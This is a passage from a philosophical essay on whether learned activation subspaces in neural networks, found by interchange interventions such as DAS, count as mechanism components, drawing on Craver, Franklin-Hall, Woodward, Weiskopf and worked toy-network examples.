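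Smolensky responded in a 1995 chapter by looking for beliefs in properties of the whole set of weights. A simplified network without hidden neurons accepts a statement if the weighted sum of the statement's input features exceeds some threshold. This condition can be stated exactly, and a given set of weights either meets it or doesn't, but no subset of the weights meets it alone. Van Gelder's idea of functional compositionality suggests something similar for memory, since a reliable procedure can recover an item that has no separate location. Neither proposal guarantees that beliefs can be gained or lost separately, as the first premise requires.

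A successful subspace intervention answers only part of this argument, because it changes activations, while Ramsey, Stich and Garon are mainly concerned with what the weights store. They point out that a belief lasts for years, far longer than a momentary pattern of activity. The intervention does show that the question in their third step can make sense for values the network is currently using. An experimenter can ask whether the price rose because of the adults or the children, and find out by swapping each value in turn. To show the same for stored beliefs, the experimenter would have to edit the weights so that the network loses one belief and keeps closely related ones.

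## Whether a subspace can be a part

Someone who thinks of parts as things with a place can accept that interventions on a learned subspace work and still deny that the subspace is a component of a mechanism:

1. Components are parts.
2. Distinct parts occupy distinct places.
3. Two subspaces of one layer occupy the same neurons.
4. So two subspaces of one layer are not two components.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to count the two diagonals of the ticket network as two components has to reject a premise.

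### What sharing a place rules out

Components are parts almost by definition. One could still hold that a mechanistic explanation also needs things that aren't parts, such as properties.

The premise about distinct places is stronger. Mechanists do give space a large role. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a mechanistic explanation shows how causes are arranged in space and time. But "distinct" can mean either "different" or "separate", and different parts of a body often aren't separate. The pancreas belongs to both the digestive system, because it makes enzymes for the gut, and the endocrine system, because it releases insulin into the blood. Biologists count these as two systems even though they share an organ. So the argument needs the weaker claim that no two parts are in exactly the same place, rather than the claim that parts never share material. The two organ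 systems satisfy the weaker claim because each has organs the other lacks.

Standard mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, supports the weaker claim, because it treats two things composed of exactly the same pieces as one thing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the axioms of mereology as too abstract and formal to capture what scientists mean by a part of a mechanism. The claim is also awkward to apply to a trained network. A direction learned by DAS will usually put some weight on every neuron in the layer, even if some of the weights are as small as 0.001. Any two such directions occupy exactly the same neurons if we count every nonzero weight, but they may overlap only partly if we ignore weights below some threshold. The argument doesn't apply to directions that overlap only partly, so the number of parts in the layer would depend on the threshold.

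In a program, a neuron's only stable place is its position in the computational graph, so whether two subspaces occupy the same neurons also depends on the choice of graph. In the programmer's graph, the ticket network's two counts share two nodes, but when the network is rewritten in rotated coordinates, each count has its own node. Insisting that only the original graph matters assumes that neurons are the right parts, which is the point in dispute. The premise is better supported in brains, where neurons are cells with positions.

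### Two calls on one wire

Telephone companies used to send many calls down one wire by giving each call its own band of frequencies. This counts against the idea that distinct parts need distinct places.

A simplified version uses only four moments in time. The first call uses a slow wave with the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), and the second uses a fast wave with the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). If the first caller sends the number 3 and the second sends 2, the voltages on the wire are

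3 × (1, 1, −1, −1) + 2 × (1, −1, 1, −1) = (5, 1, −1, −5).

The first receiver multiplies these voltages by the slow pattern, adds the products and divides by four, which gives (5 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 3. The second does the same with the fast pattern and gets (5 − 1 − 1 + 5)/4 = 2. If the first caller now sends 4, all four voltages change to (6, 2, −2, −6), but the second receiver still gets 2. The two patterns are perpendicular directions in a space with one axis for each moment, so the arithmetic is the same as in the ticket network, with moments instead of neurons.

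When two telephone calls share a wire at different frequencies, every stretch of the wire carries both. Noise at one frequency can ruin one call and leave the other clear, and an engineer explaining the fault will mention the affected channel. If a channel is a part of the telephone system, then two distinct parts can occupy the same place.

A mechanist can reply that the parts are the wire, the transmitters and the filters, and that a channel is a way of using the wire. Each call also has its own transmitter and receiver, in different places, which may be why it seems natural to count two channels. The ticket network is similar only on the input side, where adults and children can each have their own neuron, because a single output neuron reads both counts.

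A drumhead doesn't have separate ends. It can vibrate in many patterns, which physicists call modes. In the lowest mode the whole skin rises and falls together, while in the next one half rises as the other falls, and the line between them stays still. Any small vibration is a sum of modes, and the amplitude *q*ₖ of each mode obeys its own equation,

d²*q*ₖ/d*t*² = −ωₖ²*q*ₖ,

which contains no term for the other modes. A player can also alter one mode and leave the other. A finger resting lightly on the centre damps the lowest mode but barely affects the next one, because its still line runs through the centre.

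Both modes cover the whole skin, but few people would call a mode, which is a way the skin moves, a part of the drum. The drum example supports the mechanist's position more than the wire example does, because it suggests that two things in the same place can be separately changeable without being parts.

On a perfectly round drum, the still line of the second pattern can run in any direction through the centre, and the frequency is the same for all of these versions. Any two versions with perpendicular lines are enough to describe the rest, so the physics determines a two-dimensional family of vibrations but no particular pair of axes within it. Likewise, in DAS, rotating the axes inside a variable's subspace doesn't change the result of any exchange, because the experimenter exchanges the whole subspace. If DAS has found a part, that part is the subspace and not any of the axes used to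 describe it.

### Four marks of a real component

If separate changeability isn't enough, a mechanist needs to say what else a component requires. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, collects four requirements from Craver's 2007 book on explanation in neuroscience:

- A component has a stable cluster of properties.
- Researchers can detect it with several devices that are causally and theoretically independent.
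- They can manipulate it in order to change other things.
- It is plausible for the system, which means that it exists there normally and not only under contrived laboratory conditions or in disease.

None of these conditions mentions location. The adults' diagonal in the ticket network satisfies the first because each extra adult raises activity along it by the same amount, and that increase always adds 10 to the price. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Alpaca's subspaces kept working on new inputs and instructions, but BERT's supposed entailment variable turned out to be something else.

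Manipulability is the easiest requirement for a DAS subspace to meet, since DAS searches for subspaces that have the right effects when exchanged. Plausibility is harder, because a high score measures the effects of an exchange, which don't by themselves show what the subspace contributes without an intervention.

Researchers have most reason to check the requirement that a part be detectable by independent means. This requirement resembles Wimsatt's idea of robustness, that we have good grounds to think something is real when several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason agree about it. For example, Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, recounts how geneticists traced Mendel's factors to chromosomes, then to positions relative to other genes, then to visible bands, and finally to sites in DNA. Location helped because very different methods could agree on it.

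Activation space can serve some of the same purposes. Suppose one researcher finds a direction with DAS and another finds one with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the variable from the layer's activity. They can compare the two directions by measuring the angle between them. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.03, so a cosine of 0.9 would be far too high to be a coincidence. But the two methods aren't fully independent, because both learn from the researchers' labels for the variable and both assume that it lies in a flat subspace. An error in the labels or in that assumption would affect both results.

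If Franklin-Hall is right, meeting all four requirements would do little to show that a subspace is a part. She imagines a model of how a nerve cell passes on a signal. The model divides the cell into four chunks of equal length. Arriving neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. Everything in the model is true, but no neuroscientist would accept these chunks as the mechanism's parts.

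Yet quarter-neurons meet Craver's requirements. Ordinary instruments can detect their properties, an experimenter can change a chunk in order to change what the cell releases, and the chunks exist in healthy cells. Requiring stable properties does not exclude them, because almost anything has some, and insisting on the most stable ones would force mechanists to explain everything with basic physics. Franklin-Hall considers a compromise, on which the properties that matter to the behaviour should be stable in all the conditions in which the behaviour is. Quarter-neurons still qualify, because whatever enables a chunk to transmit the signal lasts as long as the cell's ability to do so. She concludes that they also pass mutual manipulability, Craver's test for relevance.

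Some directions in activation space are like quarter-neurons. Take the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the ticket network. Activity along it is 1.4*a* + 0.2*c*, a stable mixture of adults and children. Researchers can measure it, change it and find it in every ordinary run. If an experimenter swaps the activity along this direction between the party of two adults and one child and the party of six adults and three children, the first party's activations become (4.6, 7.8), which corresponds to 6.2 adults and 1.6 children. The direction has all four marks, but no sensible account of the network would list it as a part.

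Mechanists could accept whatever parts scientists use, but Franklin-Hall objects that this only describes scientists' choices without explaining why they are good. The conference paper *Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) proposes to justify the standard parts by the robust explanatory relations they enter into. That would help a cell biologist more than an interpretability researcher, who has far fewer established explanations to fit a new part into.

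### Changing one rule at a time

Woodward, whose account of causation many mechanists borrow, proposed a stricter condition. His 2002 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the generalizations governing each component, or the rules for how it behaves, be "independently changeable". An interchange intervention changes the value of a variable, whereas Woodward's condition concerns the rule that produces the value.

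The adults' diagonal meets Woodward's condition. To make the ticket network count every adult twice, one can double the weights from the adult input to both hidden neurons, so that *h*₁ = 2*a* − *c* and *h*₂ = 2*a* + *c*, without changing the rule for children. But the neurons also meet the condition, because one can double all the weights into neuron 1 without changing neuron 2. The condition therefore allows both ways of dividing the layer and gives no reason to prefer either. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) makes the related complaint that Woodward's theory of causal explanation lacks effective constraints on the choice of variables.

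Both counts are easy to change separately because their directions are perpendicular. This is harder, though not always impossible, when the directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose a layer of two neurons, with activities *h*₁ and *h*₂, represents one variable along *u* = (1, 0) and another along *w* = (0.6, 0.8). If the first variable is 2 and the second is 5, the layer's activity is 2*u* + 5*w* = (5, 4). Measuring activity along *u* gives 5 instead of 2, because *w* also points partly that way. The correct value of the first variable is *h*₁ − 0.75*h*₂ = 5 − 3 = 2, and that of the second is 1.25*h*₂ = 5.

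A source in which the first variable is 3 and the second is 1 lies at the point (3.6, 0.8). Transferring only the first variable from this source should give (6, 4).

| What the experimenter exchanges | Activations afterwards | First variable | Second variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (5, 4) | 2 | 5 |
| activity along *u* | (3.6, 4) | 0.6 | 5 |
| activity along the direction perpendicular to *w* | (5.64, 3.52) | 3 | 4.4 |
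| the first variable's value, using the correct reading | (6, 4) | 3 | 5 |

A perpendicular exchange of the kind DAS uses either gives the first variable the wrong value or disturbs the second. The exchange in the last row succeeds because it reads the variable with one set of weights and writes it along a different direction. So we need two directions to fully describe what carries the variable, one for reading it and one for writing it. The right reading direction depends on what else the layer represents.

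In superposition, features can be changed independently only for some inputs. The three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart sum to zero, so the layer's activity is zero both when all three features have strength 1 and when all three are absent. No formula can therefore recover the three strengths from the layer's activity. An experimenter can still change one feature cleanly when the others are absent. A mechanist who requires independent change could call these features parts only under certain conditions, or only to a degree, as Simon did with nearly decomposable systems.

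According to the same encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Stuart Glennan further required in 1996 that parts be real independently of their place in the mechanism, so that one could in principle take a part out and study it in another context. A direction can't be removed from a layer's neurons the way a valve can be removed from a heart. An experimenter can copy activity along the direction into another run, but this transfers only a value, and the direction exists in the second run only because the same neurons are there. The entry suggests that Glennan's requirement is probably too strong even for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts are short-lived.

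### A part, a state or a vehicle

There are three plausible things to say about what a learned subspace is, and they lead to different verdicts on the argument.

One can call a subspace a functional part. On this view, something is a part because it contributes to the phenomenon in a way we can understand, and its location is a later question, if it matters at all. According to the encyclopedia, several mechanists, including Machamer and colleagues, put function first in this way and individuate parts by what they do. It also says that components "might be distributed and might violate intuitions about the boundaries of objects". Someone who takes this view rejects the premise that distinct parts occupy distinct places, and can cite the telephone channels in support. But they must then explain why the drum's modes, or the mixture of 1.4*a* + 0.2*c*, aren't parts too.

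One can instead say that the layer is the part and that activity along a subspace is one of its states. A billiard player can change a ball's spin without changing its speed, and both properties help explain how the ball leaves the cushion. Speed and spin are in the same place, but we don't regard them as parts of the ball. The number of adults could likewise be a property of the layer. Someone who takes this view accepts the whole argument, including its conclusion.

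This isn't much of a defeat for causal abstraction, though, because mechanistic explanations need more than parts. The encyclopedia quotes Kaplan and Craver's 2011 requirement that the variables of an explanatory model in neuroscience correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features" of the mechanism. A variable that corresponds to a property of a layer satisfies this requirement, but the parts then explain very little. If one layer of Alpaca, with 4,096 coordinates, is a single part, nearly everything interesting about it lies in how its properties depend on one another. The explanation would still be mechanistic, but dividing the network into parts would have contributed only the list of layers.

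A subspace might also be a representational vehicle, the thing inside a system that carries a content. The content of the adults' diagonal is how many adults there are, and the vehicle is the activity that carries it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize interpretability researchers for blurring this distinction when they use "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Only the vehicle could be a part of the network, because the adults are outside it.

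Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for representation. The vehicle must carry information about something, the system must use that information in its task, and the vehicle must be able to misrepresent. The adults' diagonal meets all three. Its activity tracks the number of adults, and the output neuron uses it to compute the price. It can also misrepresent, because if an experimenter sets it to six when only two adults have come, the network outputs the price for six. None of the conditions requires a vehicle to have its own location.

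In 2007, Shea proposed sets of points in state space as a kind of vehicle other than the neuron. Azhar, in a 2016 paper on feedforward networks, proposed polytopes, which are regions of that space with flat sides. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, argues against identifying vehicles with single neurons because no two networks are alike, so two networks could never share a content if each content belonged to a particular neuron. That doesn't follow, since different people have different hearts and still share the valve as a type of part. But Kieval's argument does point to an advantage of patterns, which is that researchers can compare them across networks without first matching up the neurons.

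Geiger and colleagues go further, with a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. One variable records whether the first pair matches. A second variable computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but those two variables together determine it. One can therefore translate the circuit into the usual algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. To set "the first pair matches" to a new value under this translation, an experimenter has to change the first variable and replace the function that computes the second variable.

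It is hard to say what in the circuit carries the content "the first pair matches". They think a set of points in state space can't be the vehicle, so they suggest treating the vehicle as the operation that puts the circuit into the required condition. That may be an acceptable account of representation, but an operation an experimenter performs is a very odd candidate for a part. They also report a strong intuition that this circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm. The example shows that it is much easier for something to count as a vehicle, in their broad sense, than as a part. A rotated subspace is a far more ordinary case, because a fixed set of neurons carries it and its value is a weighted sum of their activations.

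Of these readings, the one that treats activity along a subspace as a state of the layer seems to need the fewest new assumptions. It fits the examples of the drum and the billiard ball, and it explains why exchanging the state can have such precise effects. It is also compatible with calling the state a vehicle. The case for calling a subspace a part would be stronger if the subspace had a job that was clearly its own.

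### Looking for parts in the weights

Activations seem ill suited to performing functions. The weights act on one layer's activations to produce the next layer's, and the activations don't persist when the next input arrives. This objection isn't decisive, since Bechtel and Abrahamsen count blood as a passive part of the heart's mechanism. But it is a reason to look for parts among the weights instead.

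*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into components, each of which is a full set of weights for the network. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible, meaning low in rank. A weight matrix of rank one reads activity along one direction and writes along another, and the non-perpendicular example needed this pair of directions.

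The ticket network's output weights show how this works. The output neuron multiplies the hidden activations by 2.5 and 7.5, and these weights are the sum of two components:

(2.5, 7.5) = (5, 5) + (−2.5, 2.5).

The component (5, 5) adds 10 to the price for each adult and nothing for children, because adding a child moves the activity by (−1, 1) and 5 × (−1) + 5 × 1 = 0. The other component adds 5 for each child and nothing for adults. Without it, the price for two adults and one child is 20. Splitting the weights by neuron, into (2.5, 0) and (0, 7.5), would give an equally accurate sum, but computing the price for a party of adults alone would then take both components instead of one. Requiring few components per input therefore favours the split by ticket type.

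Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several small networks, including one with superposition and one that spread a computation over more than one layer. A second method, from Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, learns to predict which pieces the network does not need on a given input, and tests the prediction by removing pieces at random. It works on slightly larger networks and depends less on the researcher's choice of settings. The results show that such parts can be found in networks that are very small next to a language model, when researchers already know what to look for.

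The components are better candidates for working parts than subspaces of activity are, since they persist between inputs and each transforms activity in its own way. But they don't occupy separate places, because both components of the ticket network's output use both connections. The weight 2.5, for example, is the sum of 5 from one component and −2.5 from the other. If sharing neurons disqualifies two subspaces from being parts, sharing connections should disqualify these components too. A mechanist who calls them parts has given up the premise that distinct parts occupy distinct places.

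### Whether an explanation needs real parts

So far both sides have assumed that a good explanation of the network needs to identify its parts. Weiskopf (2011) denies this for psychology in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, arguing that a cognitive model can explain an ability even if the model's components don't correspond to parts of the brain.

Craver, his opponent, holds that a diagram of boxes and arrows explains nothing unless the boxes correspond to real components. Otherwise it either redescribes the ability or describes one way the system might produce it. Weiskopf replies that evidence distinguishes an actual explanation from a possible one, whether or not the components can be localized. If someone explains a child's long division by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract, we can test for each ability separately. The equality network supports him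 on this point, since interventions on subspaces distinguished the three candidate algorithms without assigning any variable to its own neurons.

Weiskopf's main examples come from models of perception and categorization. JIM, a 1992 model by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, recognizes objects by analysing them into simple shapes such as blocks and cones. One of its layers has three separate networks, for corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions. The visual cortex may not have a separate map for each. Weiskopf says this would refute the model only if its layers were meant to match regions of the brain one for one. In his view, the model needs only some stable pattern of organization in the brain to carry out the tasks it assigns to each layer. He calls this functional abstraction, in which a modeller divides a system by the tasks it performs, even if the divisions cut across its anatomy.

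Weiskopf also defends model components that correspond to nothing in the brain. The model JIM makes distant cells fire together through links with infinite speed, which no brain could contain. He regards these links as useful fictions, since brain regions do synchronize their activity somehow.

Piccinini and Craver argue in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011) that an analysis of a system into functions is a mechanism sketch. It leaves out the structures that perform the functions and becomes a complete explanation when researchers fill them in. On their view, a functional analysis can't be independent of structure, because some structures couldn't perform the proposed functions. But they allow that a component may be too spread out for anyone to describe neatly.

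A rotated subspace gives each side some support. It looks like functional abstraction because it divides a layer by what is represented, not by neuron. But causal abstraction is much stricter than Weiskopf's account. It requires every variable to have a counterpart in the network, and changing that counterpart must have the predicted effects, so JIM's infinitely fast links would fail this test. A DAS alignment also supplies much of what Piccinini and Craver want from structure, since it specifies which activations of which neurons correspond to each value.

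Their remaining disagreement is partly about what the word "component" means. Weiskopf says that cognitive models have components with no counterpart in the brain, at least if a component has to be a distinct and relatively localized thing, such as an ion channel or a strand of DNA. Piccinini and Craver don't require this. If the structures that count as components can be diffuse and overlap completely, many of the models Weiskopf calls non-mechanistic would count as mechanistic, though not the ones with useful fictions. If components can't overlap completely, Weiskopf is right that some good explanations aren't mechanistic. Explanations of neural networks by rotated subspaces would then be among them, unless the variables count as properties of layers.

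## Whether constitution requires location

Whether a subspace is a part depends partly on how one uses the word "part". Mechanists also ask a narrower question about what makes something a component of the mechanism for a particular phenomenon. Most of them start from the answer in Craver's 2007 book, which gives three conditions, only one of which concerns location.

### Craver's three conditions

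One can explain a phenomenon by finding what led to it or what it consists of. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), illustrate the difference with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A causal explanation could describe how worms evolved this response. A constitutive explanation describes what happens inside the worm between the touch and the retreat, which involves touch-sensitive neurons, the motor neurons they signal to and the muscles that contract. Craver calls these parts constitutively relevant to the retreat, unlike the many other things in the worm that play no part in it.

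Let *S* be the worm and ψ its backing away, and let *X* be one of its neurons and φ the neuron's firing. As Craver and colleagues restate his view, three conditions are enough to show that *X*'s φ-ing is constitutively relevant to *S*'s ψ-ing:

1. *X* is a part of *S*.
2. In the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to *X*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing.
3. In the same conditions, some change to *S*'s ψ-ing changes *X*'s φ-ing.

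The last two conditions, one bottom-up and one top-down, make up mutual manipulability. Craver defines them using Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, which changes its target and affects other things only through that target. If an experimenter sets φ to φ₁ in this way, ψ takes the value *f*(φ₁). If the experimenter sets ψ to ψ₁, φ takes the value *g*(ψ₁). Biologists already perform the experiments that these conditions come from. They destroy a neuron and see whether the worm still backs away, stimulate it and see whether the worm backs away without a touch, or touch the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

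Location matters only through the parthood condition, which philosophers word in different ways. Craver and colleagues require only that *X* be a part of *S*. The wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "spatially within *S*". Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), require that *X* and its behaviour be spatiotemporal parts of *S* and its behaviour. All these versions relate a component to the whole rather than to other components, so none prevents two components from being in the same place.

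### What the parthood condition is for

A car engine makes it easier to see which condition excludes what. Here the phenomenon is the engine's running at a certain speed.

| Candidate | Is it inside the engine or its compartment? | Does changing it change how the engine runs? | Does changing how the engine runs change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fuel injector | yes | yes | yes |
| a wombat asleep in the engine compartment | yes | not reliably | not reliably |
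| the ignition key | no | yes | no |
| the warmth of the garage | no | no | yes |
| a driver who listens to the engine | no | yes | yes |

Mutual manipulability already excludes an ordinary cause such as the key, a side effect such as the warm garage, and idle contents such as the wombat. The parthood condition would not exclude the wombat, which is inside. It is needed only to exclude the driver, who presses the pedal according to how the engine sounds.

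The parthood condition therefore serves only to exclude things outside the system that interact with it in both directions. A neural network's training program is one such thing. It adjusts the weights, which changes the network's answers, and those answers determine the next adjustment, but the program isn't a component of the network.

Side effects can also occur inside a system. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which increases when a person performs a mental task. Preventing the increase doesn't prevent the person from performing the task. Because the blood is inside the brain, its location can't rule it out as a component, so Craver relies on the bottom-up condition to exclude it.

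Bert Leuridan objects that the parthood condition presupposes what it should help to explain. To know whether something lies within a mechanism, we have to know where the mechanism ends, and mechanists decide that by asking what is relevant to the phenomenon. The objection matters less for an artificial network, because we can let *S* be the whole network, whose boundary the programmer has already set, and ask only which of its contents are relevant.

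### Lying within a system and having a place of one's own

Containment is easy to confuse with exclusive occupation. A component meets the first requirement if it lies within the system, and the second if no other component is in the same place.

A learned subspace has an address inside the network. A language model divides text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer has a separate vector for each token. A researcher who finds a variable with DAS can say which layer and token it belongs to, such as layer 9 and the classification token in BERT. Exchanging the variable overwrites activations only at that layer and token. But the subspace doesn't occupy this address exclusively, because every other subspace of the same vector shares it.

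Craver's conditions require only containment. Mechanists have other reasons for caring about location, though, and one of these might require more.

One reason to require that a mechanism contain its components is to distinguish constitution from causation. Craver and colleagues use David Lewis's principle that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, which neither overlap nor imply each other. Saying a whole sentence doesn't cause one to say its first half. Likewise, a neuron's firing can't cause an animal's retreat if the retreat includes that firing. To be distinguished from a cause, a component has to overlap with the whole, and containment ensures that it does.

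Lewis's principle requires causes and effects to differ in place or in time, so components can satisfy it without each having a place of its own. The principle seems to threaten components that share neurons because the components of a mechanism are supposed to affect one another, and overlapping events can't. In a layered network, however, two subspaces of one layer don't act on each other. They act on later layers, which have other neurons. In a recurrent network, a layer's activity at one moment affects the same layer at the next, so one subspace can affect another on the same neurons. These are still distinct events because they happen at different times.

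Location is also useful as evidence. Craver and colleagues mention that researchers can infer causal facts from spatial ones, such as two things being on opposite sides of a membrane or two neurons not synapsing with each other. Similar inferences work in a language model that writes from left to right. While it processes a text, nothing at one token can affect an earlier token, and at any one token a later layer can't affect an earlier layer. These limits hold for subspaces as well as neurons, since they depend only on layer and token. But researchers can't use them to separate two subspaces of one vector, and have to use interventions instead. When subspaces share neurons, researchers therefore lose one kind of evidence. This makes discovery harder, but it isn't a reason to deny that the subspaces are components.

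Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* quotes Michael Silberstein, who raises a broader worry. Silberstein argues that properties of a whole brain network constrain what it does, and that researchers can't understand these properties by dividing the brain into localizable parts. He thinks mechanists can either insist on localization and accept that much of neuroscience isn't mechanistic, or give it up and risk making "mechanistic explanation" trivial. In his view, mechanistic explanations differ from merely causal or dynamical ones in their "compositional or constitutive character".

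That would be a serious problem for a mechanist who gave up parthood altogether. But a whole can be composed of overlapping things, provided they belong to it. An explanation that refers to two subspaces of one layer still explains what the network does by what goes on inside it, so containment is enough to preserve the feature Silberstein wants to protect.

### Interventions that move two things at once

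Baumgartner and Gebharter think the problem with Craver's test is instead the top-down condition. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells suddenly release potassium, lose pressure and collapse, and the folding consists in these changes. The folding therefore can't change unless something in the cells changes too. In philosophical terms, the folding supervenes on what the cells do.

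Now suppose a botanist touches a leaf to intervene on the folding. An ideal intervention would affect the cells only by way of the folding. But the folding consists in what the cells do and doesn't act on them, so the touch must affect them by a separate route. An intervention that acts along two routes is called "fat-handed". Every way of changing the folding has this defect, so nothing could satisfy Craver's top-down condition if it requires ideal interventions. If every component had to meet that condition, no mechanism would have components.

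Rotated coordinates face the same difficulty. The small network that computes "and" has hidden neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its rotated coordinates *y*₁ and *y*₂ equal the two inputs. An experimenter who gives it the input (0, 1) can intervene in two ways:

| What the experimenter sets | Neurons (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Rotated coordinates (*y*₁, *y*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) |
| *y*₁ to 1 | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) |
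| *h*₁ to 0.60 | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.88, 0.68) |

The intervention on *y*₁ changes both neurons but leaves *y*₂ at 1, so it is fat-handed if the layer is described by its neurons and surgical if it is described by the rotated coordinates. In the rotated coordinates, the intervention on *h*₁ is fat-handed, because it changes both *y*₁ and *y*₂. The operations are the same under either description, so whether an intervention is surgical depends on the choice of variables. The intervention on *y*₁ is fat-handed only if we already assume that neurons are the right variables, so its fat-handedness can't be used to show that they are.

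Woodward addressed the general problem in a paper circulated in 2011 and published in 2015. To test whether one variable affects another, an experimenter normally holds the other variables fixed. Woodward exempts variables that supervenience or a definition links to the ones under test. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether *y*₁ affects the network's answer should hold *y*₂ fixed but not *h*₁ and *h*₂, because *y*₁ can't change while both neurons are fixed. Similarly, an experimenter testing the effect of a building's average temperature wouldn't hold the temperature of every room constant.

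With this exemption, *y*₁ is a cause of the network's answer, because changing *y*₁ from 0 to 1 when *y*₂ is 1 changes the answer from "false" to "true". But *h*₁ is also a cause, because the same exemption allows both rotated coordinates to change when the experimenter varies *h*₁ and holds *h*₂ fixed. Woodward's proposal therefore removes an objection to rotated coordinates but gives no reason to prefer them.

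Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that Craver's test fails even with the exemption. If a touch now counts as an intervention on the folding, and the cells change as a result, Woodward's definition implies that the folding causes the changes in the cells. By similar reasoning, the cells cause the folding. Most mechanists deny this, because they think constitution isn't causation. To avoid this result, Baumgartner and Gebharter add that a cause must be able to change before its effect. The folding and the cells change together, so neither causes the other. The same holds for *y*₁ and the two neurons.

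This makes the test consistent, but the evidence it provides is still inconclusive. A single touch that affects both the folding and the cells will change them together even if neither makes up the other, just as one switch can turn on both a lamp and a fan. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore add a further criterion, that every intervention on the whole must also change some component. Suppose botanists find many ways to make a mimosa fold, and all of them also change the cells. The best explanation is that the folding consists in what the cells do. Since the criterion covers every possible intervention, experiments can support the claim that it is met but can't prove it.

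A formula gives a coordinate in terms of its neurons, so there is nothing to discover about how they are related. Every change in *y*₁ changes at least one neuron, and every change in *h*₁ changes at least one rotated coordinate. An experimenter can also change either *y*₁ or *h*₁ by changing the other. Without the parthood condition, the criterion would therefore count the two neurons as constituents of the coordinate and the two coordinates as constituents of the neuron. The mimosa case isn't circular in this way, because the folding doesn't determine what every cell does, whereas the two coordinates together determine both neurons.

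Baumgartner and Gebharter retain the parthood condition, which breaks the loop because neuron 1 is part of the layer but the layer isn't part of neuron 1. Containment therefore gives neurons a priority that manipulation doesn't, since they help make up the activity along a direction but that activity doesn't help make them up. This fits the view that such activity is a state of the layer. It gives no reason to exclude *y*₁ or *y*₂ from the whole network's mechanism, because both lie within the network.

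### Between the input and the output

Craver and colleagues respond to the charge of fat-handedness by redescribing top-down experiments. A biologist who taps a worm on the head sets the starting conditions for its retreat and then observes what happens, rather than intervening on the whole retreat. They therefore treat a phenomenon as a process with an input, ψ_in, and an output, ψ_out, and hold that a component is whatever lies causally between the two.

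They also drop the parthood condition. If *S* is only a name for everything that takes part in the process, requiring *X* to be a part of *S* adds nothing. And some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank or the scattering of light that makes the sky blue, don't belong to any bounded thing.

In place of Craver's conditions they put four, which together are enough to establish that *X*'s activity is a component:

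- **Inhibition.** If an experimenter supplies the input but suppresses *X*'s activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation.** If the experimenter stimulates *X*'s activity, the output occurs.
- **Activation.** If the experimenter supplies the input and the output occurs, *X*'s activity occurs too.
- **Matching.** The activity is of the same kind in all of these experiments, and its values lie in overlapping ranges.

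Matching is necessary because a variable can respond to the input over one range and affect the output over another. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a sensory neuron fire faster, and extremely fast firing can kill the neuron. But brushing can't make the neuron fire fast enough to kill it, so the firing isn't a step between the brushing and the neuron's death.

We can apply these conditions to the "and" network. In this example, its second input stays on throughout, and the phenomenon is the change from "false" to "true" when the first input comes on.

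| Candidate | Its value as the first input comes on | Output if the experimenter holds it at the old value | Output if the experimenter gives it the new value with the first input off |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | from 0 to 1 | −1.20 (false) | 0.08 (true) |
| *h*₁ | from −0.34 to 0.60 | −0.86 (false) | −0.26 (false) |
| *h*₂ | from 0.94 to 1.28 | −0.26 (false) | −0.86 (false) |
| *y*₂ | stays at 1 | 0.08 (true) | −1.20 (false) |

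Only *y*₁ meets all four conditions. Suppressing either neuron's change prevents the answer "true", but giving either neuron its new value isn't enough to produce it. To get "true" from neuron 1 alone, an experimenter has to set it above 0.86, but it never exceeds 0.60 during this phenomenon, so the values don't match. Changing both neurons together produces "true" because this is the same intervention as setting *y*₁. A neuron that fails the test may still be a component, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Each neuron lies on a path from the first input to the answer.

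The phenomenon also depends on the other coordinate, *y*₂, because if *y*₂ is 0, the answer stays "false" when the first input comes on. But *y*₂ doesn't respond to the first input. Craver and colleagues discuss a similar case, the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling won't move the bicycle without the bracket, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. They count it as a component that their experiments can't detect. Similarly, *y*₂ is a standing condition, while *y*₁ carries the change from input to output, though both are on the same two neurons. Betweenness lets us distinguish their roles without giving them separate locations.

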